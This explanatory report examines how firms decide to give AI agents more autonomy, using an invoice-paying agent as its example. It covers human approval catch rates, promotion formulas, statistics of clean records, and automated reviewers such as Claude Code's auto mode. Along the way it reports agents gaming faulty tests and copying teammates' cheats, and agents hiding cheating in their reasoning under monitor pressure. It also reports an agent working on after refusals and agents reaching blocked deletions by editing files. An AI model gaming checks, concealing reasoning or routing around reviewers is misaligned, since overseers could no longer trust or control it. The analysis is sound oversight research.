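The last column leaves out the $20 cost of each wrongly refused payment. At a 13.6% catch rate, 36 wrong refusals among the 990 good payments would cancel the gain. Neither experiment involved payments to suppliers, so the company shouldn't expect these exact results. But across this range of catch rates, the same approval step could save it almost $10,000 or cost more than it saves.

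### What people say about their own checking

It would be cheaper to ask reviewers how carefully they check. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. The questions about permission requests went to the 107 who had noticed such requests or were unsure whether they had:

| Statement | Share of the 107 |
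|---|---|
| Check write, delete and privilege requests more closely | 76.6% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The interviews help explain why people became less careful. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing.

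These survey answers suggest more care than the testers showed in Anthropic's experiment. If 47.7% of the testers had read the planted prompt carefully and recognised the danger, nearly half would have refused it. Perhaps fewer people read carefully than say they do, or many read carefully but don't understand the command. The testers may also have cared less about the systems in the experiment than practitioners care about their own. The survey and the experiment involved different people, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

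The most encouraging answer is that 76.6% look harder at risky requests, because reviewers who skim harmless prompts and study dangerous ones could still stop a high share of harmful actions. Anthropic's result counts against this, since most testers approved planted commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found only a modest difference between types of action. Of those surveyed, 36% often approved access to the internet and outside services without close review, compared with 21% for access to passwords and other secrets.

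People may also misjudge which requests are risky. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. But read-only access can still leak secrets, as in the mailbox example in the second section. Players of the browser game missed requests to read secrets such as cloud passwords about three times as often as obviously destructive requests. Some may have approved the read requests without realising that the file held secrets.

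Survey results can also depend on how the question is worded. Only 20.6% told Salerno and colleagues that they approve by default, but 64% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The second measure is much broader, because it includes developers who often approve package installations without close review but read everything else. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers in that study who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so managers shouldn't assume that a developer who reads code carefully also reads the approval prompts.

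Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more incidents, so this doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it suggests that warning staff about past incidents won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

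Confidence barely tracked success in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 misses they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The gap between confidence and performance was even larger in *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested 303 people on agents that attackers had turned against their users. About 75% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% identified the attack. The 2.7% isn't comparable with the catch rates above, because identifying an attack is harder than refusing a suspicious request.

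Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful, as long as each person's answers are compared only with their own. In *Looks Fine to Me*, sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. The researchers learned little from comparing ratings between people, because people use the scale differently.

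A third of practitioners admit they have become less careful, and records of real reviews support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines. The typical code change stayed about the same size. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

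This looks like declining scrutiny, though some reviewers may have learned which of an agent's changes they could safely accept. Like other approval logs, these records don't include a catch rate. Salerno and colleagues think their figure of 33.6% is probably too low, because people may not notice or admit that they have become careless.

Even a refusal doesn't always stop an agent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging with it. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits those refusals had set. An experiment that counts only the answers to prompts would have recorded each refusal as a success.

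## What a clean record proves when an agent is promoted

Before promoting the invoice agent to the fourth stage, a manager has to predict how it will behave without the clerk's review, based on how it behaved under that review. Several published rules give a formula for this prediction. They measure different things, but all depend partly on how rarely a person objected.

### How promotion rules work

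AWS gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, calculated over its latest 50 actions from five measures:

| Measure | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Completing tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Staying within boundaries and permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Keeping to a usual pattern of tool use |
| Compliance | 20% | Reasoning before acting and following guardrails |
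| Efficiency | 15% | Avoiding retries and waste |

Suppose the invoice agent scores 100 on everything except safety, where it scores 0. Its total is 80, which is enough for AWS's trusted tier, where an agent may execute actions itself. That tier starts at 71. To prevent this, AWS also requires a minimum safety score, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its total. AWS gives no value for the minimum, so each company has to choose one.

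A margin stops agents from repeatedly moving between tiers, but it adds little evidence that an agent is safe. An agent enters a tier only if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of that tier for the whole 50-action window, but it drops out only at the bottom itself. For the trusted tier, those thresholds are 76 and 71. Without the margin, an agent with a score near 71 could gain and lose the payment tool several times a day.

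AWS promotes on the score alone. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, also require a person's decision. Their rule covers one skill at a time and compares successive blocks of the agent's work. The agent moves up only if:

- people corrected a smaller share of its work than they did three blocks earlier
- that share is also below a fixed limit
- enough of the work passes an automated quality scorer, if the company has a validated one
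- a person authorizes the promotion and the system records it

The formula as written requires corrections to fall, so an agent that never needed any would never be promoted. An agent whose clerk gradually stops checking can meet the requirement easily. If the agent gets 10% of payments wrong throughout, but the clerk goes from catching 60% of the errors to catching 15%, corrections fall from 6% of payments to 1.5%, which counts as an improvement under the formula. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but did not test whether the promotion rule picks reliable agents.

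*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, counts working cycles instead of actions. An agent must spend at least three cycles at the lowest tier, five at the next and eight at the third, keeping its error rate below a threshold and making no critical errors. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's example, it would need at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. That gives slow-developing problems time to appear, but one cycle could contain five payments or 5,000. Bara describes the numbers as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

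Jarmak discusses another proposed starting point, promoting an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. That cutoff came with no measurement to support it. An agent could reach it without improving if its team approves almost everything.

### How many clean actions are enough

Assume for now that the clerk catches every error. If an agent fails at rate *p* and each action is independent of the others, the chance that it completes *n* actions without a failure is

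(1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that fails 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 50 actions cleanly. Agents with higher failure rates would do so even less often. Statisticians therefore say that 50 clean actions leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Clean actions in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time at 60 payments a week |
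|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | Under a week |
| 299 | 1% | 5 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 weeks |

The 25.9% bound comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which criticises the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. The paper stresses that the bound is not a forecast. Laplace's rule, used in the fourth section, gives an agent with ten clean actions a one-in-12 chance of failing on the next, and an agent with 50 a one-in-52 chance. A nearly perfect agent and a fairly bad one can both produce a short clean record.

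At the prices used earlier, a $2 review that catches every harmful payment by the invoice agent pays for itself if more than one payment in 1,000 would lose the company $2,000. The manager would need about 3,000 clean payments, nearly a year's worth, to justify dropping the review on the record alone. After 50 clean payments, the record is still compatible with three or four harmful payments a week, which would cost about $7,000 a week.

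A failure doesn't have to rule out promotion, but it raises the number of actions needed to qualify. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

Some companies might prefer to restart the count after each failure, as Taneja and Weber's own system does. This gives an unreliable agent unlimited attempts, so it is less strict than it sounds. A run of 59 clean actions is supposed to rule out a 5% failure rate, but they calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time needs only 392 approvals, on average, to complete one. They present this figure as the amount of review promotion requires, but it also shows how soon an unreliable agent gets promoted. At 60 payments a week, it would take under seven weeks on average.

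AWS's rolling window has the same weakness. The same agent would need about 240 payments on average, or four weeks' work, to produce 50 clean ones in a row, and AWS's score does not require a perfect window. A bad agent with a 5% chance of passing a test once has a higher chance of passing if it can take the test repeatedly.

When a company tests many agents or tasks, some will also pass by luck. If 100 of them are all exactly at the limit, about five will pass on the first attempt. Even a correctly promoted agent can still fail. Taneja and Weber point out that at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

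The formula also assumes that every action is an independent test. If the agent's 50 payments went to five suppliers, and its usual mistake is to misread a supplier's invoice layout, the company has seen only about five independent cases, which leaves an upper bound of 45%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, warns of the same problem in robot trials that share an operator or a setup.

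Published claims of zero failures can also measure very different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined such claims by AI developers. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted separate tasks with 30 attempts at each. A manager who reads "no failures" in an agent's file should ask what was counted and who chose the cases.

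This arithmetic assumes the company knows nothing about the agent, although it may know a lot from the vendor's tests or from other customers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses self-driving cars as its example, notes that some systems must be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could never feasibly demonstrate it. Its method combines the operating record with cautious assumptions based on earlier knowledge. An invoice company could do the same and might need far fewer than 3,000 payments, if the earlier knowledge concerns the same agent doing similar work.

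### When the reviewer misses the errors

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two questions about a medical trial that reports no side effects: how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The calculation above covers only the number of cases. How thorough the search was depends on the clerk's attention.

If the clerk never corrects a payment that was right, then

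observed correction rate = error rate × catch rate

and the chance that *n* reviewed payments bring no correction is

(1 − error rate × catch rate)^*n*

This table shows how often different agents would get through 50 reviewed payments without a correction:

| Agent's error rate | Clerk catches everything | Clerk catches 59.6% | Clerk catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 74% | 93% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% | 71% |
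| 20% | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 25% |

The two lower catch rates come from the experiments by Yan and Anthropic described in the previous section. Neither experiment involved accounts clerks, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't predict what any company would see.

An agent that gets one payment in five wrong still has a one-in-four chance of a spotless record if the least attentive clerk reviews its work. An agent with a 5% error rate reviewed by this clerk is also more likely to have a spotless record than an agent with a 1% error rate reviewed by a clerk who catches every error. A company that compares departments by their agents' records may therefore promote the worse agent because its reviewer was less careful.

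The table also shows how little a manager can learn from such a record. Suppose half of all candidate agents never make mistakes and the other half get 5% of payments wrong. Before seeing any record, the manager should put the chance that an agent is bad at 50%. Fifty clean payments reduce that chance to 7% if the clerk catches every mistake, but only to 42% if the clerk catches 13.6% of them, and it stays at 50% if the clerk catches none.

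More payments can make up for weak reviewing, but only in very large numbers. At a catch rate of 13.6%, 50 clean payments leave an upper bound of 43% on the error rate instead of 5.8%. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 22,000 payments, or seven years at 60 a week. These figures hold only if the company knows the catch rate, which it can estimate only by testing the clerk on planted cases. If the clerk's attention declines as the agent's record grows, later payments add less evidence than earlier ones.

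An overcautious clerk can make an agent look less reliable than it is. If the clerk wrongly corrects 2% of good payments, an agent that never makes a mistake has a 36% chance of getting through 50 payments without a correction. A manager who wants to promote the agent therefore has a reason to prefer a lenient clerk.

AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score cannot exceed 70. Careless approval therefore raises the cap. Suppose 5% of the invoice agent's proposed payments are harmful, its other four measures contribute 56.5 points to its total score, and only the cap holds down its safety score. If a clerk rejects exactly the harmful payments, the safety score is capped at 95 and the total is 75.5, just short of the 76 needed for the trusted tier. If a clerk reviewing the same agent catches only 13.6% of the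 harmful payments, the cap rises to 99.3 and the total to 76.4, so the agent is promoted.

The cap makes less than a point of difference here, so it matters only to agents near a boundary. AWS also has evidence that doesn't depend on the clerk. It inserts artificial cases with known correct behaviour into the agent's work. It also tests each new version with attacks before release and blocks any version that makes even one unauthorized tool call. These checks can catch an agent that a careless clerk would pass, but only on the kinds of problem the engineers thought to include.

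Corrections can also disappear from the record when the clerk fixes a payment and then approves it. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its dates or the customer it covers. The approval rate is 100%, but an agent working alone would repeat the same mistake every time. If the invoice clerk often corrects the account number before clicking "approve", the manager needs to see those edits.

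Even if a clerk reviews perfectly, the approvals don't show what happens once the clerk is gone. Taneja and Weber note that the record measures how often failures get through review, but the company needs to know how often they would occur without review. They know of no way to estimate that second rate from the approval record alone.

### When a sound record does not carry over

An agent's record can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how it will perform in the job it is about to get. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. In one example, a company approves a trading agent after testing it in calm markets. When a severe disruption hits the market, the agent and its test results don't change, but the results no longer justify letting it trade alone.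 Shajari tested the paper's proposed controls only in simulated trading.

The simplest mismatch between an agent's record and its promotion occurs when the new permission covers a different class of action. Jarmak observes that hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords, because a bad restart is usually easy to reverse, while a bad password change can lock people out of the recovery system. Similarly, a year of correct payments to existing suppliers is weak evidence that the invoice agent can be trusted to add new ones.

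The agent may also change while its permissions stay the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six kinds of change that can make an earlier approval out of date:

| What changes | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its memory | The vendor switches to a new model |
| Tools and access | The company connects a second bank |
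| Delegation | The agent starts passing scans to a helper agent |
| The phase of the task | The agent goes from drafting payments to sending them |
| The sources that influence it | Text from an invoice becomes a saved rule |
| The controls around it | Someone relaxes the approval policy |

A promotion changes the phase but not the agent, which makes the change easy to overlook. A drafting error at the second stage takes the clerk a minute to fix, while the same error at the fourth stage sends money out, so an error rate that was fine for drafts may be far too high for payments.

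Zhang and Zhang propose that a company list in advance which kinds of change leave an agent's permissions in place, and suspend the permissions when any other kind occurs. They present a formal model and have not measured how often outdated approvals cause harm. AWS reruns its tests after each change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, but it doesn't mention resetting the agent's score.

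Throwing away the record after every update would also be wasteful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence gathered before a software change to the new version. One of them depends on the assumption that the change was an improvement. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall and still misread invoices that the old one handled correctly, so the company would have to test that assumption on its own invoices.

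Cases can also get harder after promotion. During the trial, staff may have kept the unusual invoices for themselves. And a fraudster who learns that nobody reviews payments under $2,000 can start sending invoices for $1,900. The earlier record would not contain such invoices because there was no reason to send them.

### When the agent works among other agents

Companies usually test an agent alone, but a promoted agent may share files and logs with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that this sharing can completely change an agent's behaviour. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

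The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade them from bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test cases. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

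These results come from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No submission in these networks carried an "accepted" label. A manager who tested this model on its own would have correctly found that it was fairly honest when working alone.

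The effect varied between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it saw no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it saw one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

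The cheating persisted only in some cases. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% baseline. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not fully pass. An agent processing invoices is seldom in that position, but it can be if the payment software requires a purchase order number for a genuine bill that has none. One agent might enter a made-up number, the software might accept it, and other agents might find the entry in a shared log.

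In that situation, a careless clerk could hide an error from the manager, and each approval would also mark the trick as acceptable for the next agent that reads the log. Vaid found that when an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents that saw both the cheat and the warning went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting the log later would help only partly.

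An agent may also behave differently depending on how it expects people to check its work. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working in teams with an empty record, which did not read that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68. The groups also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that describing the check to an agent can affect whether it follows the rules.

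Training can strengthen this effect. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Weber and Taneja's design could have a similar problem, because it uses people's corrections to steer the agent and may later use them to retrain it. Such an agent could learn to avoid corrections, including by making errors that the clerk doesn't notice. Neither study shows an agent behaving well to win a promotion. Still, a company would be wise to keep the agent's instructions about review the same before and after promotion, and not to let it know which payments someone will check.

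### Evidence that would justify a promotion

Supporters of staged permissions can answer much of this by collecting better evidence than approvals. The most useful addition is to check what happened after approval. The company could pick payments at random, call each supplier on a number it already had, and ask whether the money arrived. This would reveal an altered account number that both the agent and the clerk missed.

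Task records often lack independent checks. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 sessions in which a developer worked with a coding agent. They estimate that no independent check ran after the last edit in 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code. Of 322 items that the agent marked as done after editing, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the "done" mark. A promotion rule that counted completed items would have treated all 322 as successes.

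The data came from one developer, and the logs would not show tests that the developer ran elsewhere, so the true gap may be smaller. But the researchers recorded only whether a check ran, not whether it passed. A pass isn't always proof either, because the cheats in Vaid's experiments passed the automated tests. Vaid recommends accepting an agent's work only after it passes tests that the agent can't see.

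Thorough checks cost more per payment but can be cheaper overall. If a quick review catches 13.6% of errors, a check that catches all of them provides as much evidence as about seven quick reviews. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the company would need 299 clean thorough checks or about 2,200 clean quick ones. If quick reviews cost $2 each, thorough checks would be cheaper overall at any price below about $14.70 each. The company also should not count last week's payments as clean yet, because a supplier may not complain about a missing payment until the bill is overdue.

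Jarmak recommends a separate record for each class of action, including proposals that people rejected, edited or left unanswered. Leaving out rejected proposals hides the agent's failures and makes it look better. The record should also identify the reviewer and the version of the agent, because it describes how those two performed together, and a different reviewer or a new model could produce different results.

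Before collecting the record, the company should decide what failure rate it can accept and how many cases it needs to show that the agent fails no more often than that. If the manager wants to check the results continuously, the statistics have to account for the repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for doing this. After each test, it updates an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testing can stop once the bound falls below a limit set in advance, and the method controls the risk of stopping too early. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the test cases come independently from the same source as the real work. A fraudster who adapts would break that assumption.

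*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for deciding which cases to check. Experts evaluate the answers that each possible rule would release without review. The method then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a set limit, with a known risk of choosing wrongly. The invoice company could use it to compare caps of $200, $500 and $2,000. It would judge each cap by the payments below it, since an agent with a good overall record might still do poorly on small invoices.

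A lower cap also reduces the evidence needed. If a payment can lose at most $200, a $2 review is worth keeping only while more than 1% of payments are harmful, and 299 clean payments would be enough to rule that out. With a $40 cap, the threshold rises to 5%, and 59 clean payments would be enough. The company could start with the low cap and raise it as thorough checks accumulate. Engineers have proposed a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which early limits contain the risk while safe operation builds evidence for the next step.

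Zhang and Zhang would add a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority. How much the agent may use below that ceiling could depend on its record, but raising the ceiling would require a new decision by a person. They also argue that evidence the agent can produce itself should not count as a security guarantee, so the agent's own report that a payment succeeded would carry much less weight than the supplier's confirmation.

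For some actions, a clean record should not be grounds for promoting an agent. Jarmak argues that when serious failures are too rare for a company to measure, even a perfect record cannot justify giving the agent wider authority. Taneja and Weber's system permanently excludes 13 of its 33 classes of action, including access to credentials and destructive commands. The invoice company should probably exclude changes to a supplier's bank details, because one wrong change could redirect every later payment. If the company makes 60 such changes a year, collecting 3,000 clean ones would take 50 years. At about five changes a month, a clerk has time to phone each supplier before the change takes effect.

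## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A company that doubts its human approvers are paying attention can hand the approvals to a second AI model. This automated reviewer checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Current versions start ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a user or administrator has chosen another setting. At a company that had never changed the setting, the new default replaced a developer's approval of each command with a model's. This widens the agent's authority as much as many promotions do, without requiring a manager to review the agent's record first.

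### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes deleting several branches (parallel versions of the code) from the company's shared server. Claude Code goes through a fixed order, and the first step that matches usually settles the matter:

1. A deny-rule blocks the action, an ask-rule shows the developer an ordinary prompt, and a narrow allow-rule lets the action run.
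2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, run without review, apart from exceptions such as edits to protected files.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, the model that acts as reviewer.

The branch deletion reaches the classifier unless the developer has a rule for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes two stages of review. The first stage is quick, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

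The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and what the tools returned, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. A payment reviewer built the same way would see the account number in the agent's request but not the supplier record with the usual number, so it could not detect the altered invoice from the first section.

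The classifier's instructions are strict about consent. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. If the classifier blocks a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, replying "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block, because the reply has to name the branch. That approval normally covers one action. Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but Claude Code does not store these as rules. A limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny-rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

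Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees ordinary permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. If no user is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

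OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, covers fewer actions. Codex works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives tool outputs and can look up missing facts. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

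Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route. After the other three, it stopped to wait for a person. Without the reviewer, a person would have faced all 720 prompts.

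The reviewer approved 99% of the requests, but as with the two clerks in the first section, the approval rate alone can't show how well it works. It also blocked 90.3% of the overreach cases that OpenAI generated for testing, which is better evidence.

### What a person would have added

Anthropic gave its classifier the same dangerous commands that it had planted in front of 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

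| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the classifier or the tester had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were therefore probably harder for people to catch too, although this is less certain if many testers saw the same few commands.

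These numbers don't measure how people would respond if the system sent them only the hard cases. The testers saw each dangerous command unmarked in a stream of ordinary prompts. Someone who gets one prompt a day, with a warning that the request looks doubtful, has more time and more reason to read it. But that may not be enough. In Yan's study, people who saw only the actions a model had escalated blocked no more overreach than people who saw every action.

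Another problem is deciding which cases are hard. The classifier allowed those 116 commands, so in auto mode no person would have seen them. A person mainly sees what the classifier has repeatedly blocked, and can overrule it. In the experiment, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (85%). A developer who sees a prompt after three blocks has had a much stronger warning than the testers did, so developers may approve a far smaller share, but the experiment didn't measure this.

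### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

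Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The main weakness of the comparison is that users chose their own review mode. Anthropic advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. Developers who follow this advice do their riskiest work with manual approval, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

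The percentages also depend on how many sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm, and the pipeline flags all six. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions overall, the shares with serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either group, or say how often people agreed with the model's grades. A much better test would assign the starting mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

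### How often the classifier blocks acceptable work

In March, Anthropic reported that the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions, based on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The slower stage corrects most of those errors but also lets through some harmful actions that the quick stage would have blocked. On 52 real cases of overreach, the quick stage alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the 52 were a random sample.

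A false refusal rate of 0.4% can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six would be wrong. In auto mode these mistakes do little harm, because the agent usually finds another route. If every block went to a person instead, that person would soon learn that a block rarely means danger, much as Chrome users learned to ignore identity warnings.

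Anthropic's August article gives no newer false refusal rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But at a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a session that sends 26 acceptable actions to the classifier has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto's figure could therefore have occurred even if the classifier had never stopped a harmful action.

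### When nobody has stated the boundary

Outside researchers found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 operations tasks that left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Some of these never reached the classifier, which doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. Such edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. For example, when the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the overreach and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues point out that these tasks differ so much from everyday traffic that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

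In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues investigated the cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of unauthorized actions and 10% of authorized ones, so its blocks were a poor guide to whether an action was authorized.

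In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that counted as overreach, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

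The researchers then added one sentence to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and, in most tasks, software component. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without that sentence:

| Product | Catch rate, original request | Catch rate, scope stated | False refusals, original request | False refusals, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
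| Codex | 8% | 74–80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models did not reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 cases of overreach with a stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model returned a refusal instead of a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions in a separate set, up from 23.

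More information about the targets helped only after someone had stated the scope. When nine models took the same test, the miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the models also received the tool outputs. Stating the scope cut the rate to 9%, and adding the tool outputs then lowered it to 2%. This makes sense, because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if the task excludes colleagues' files.

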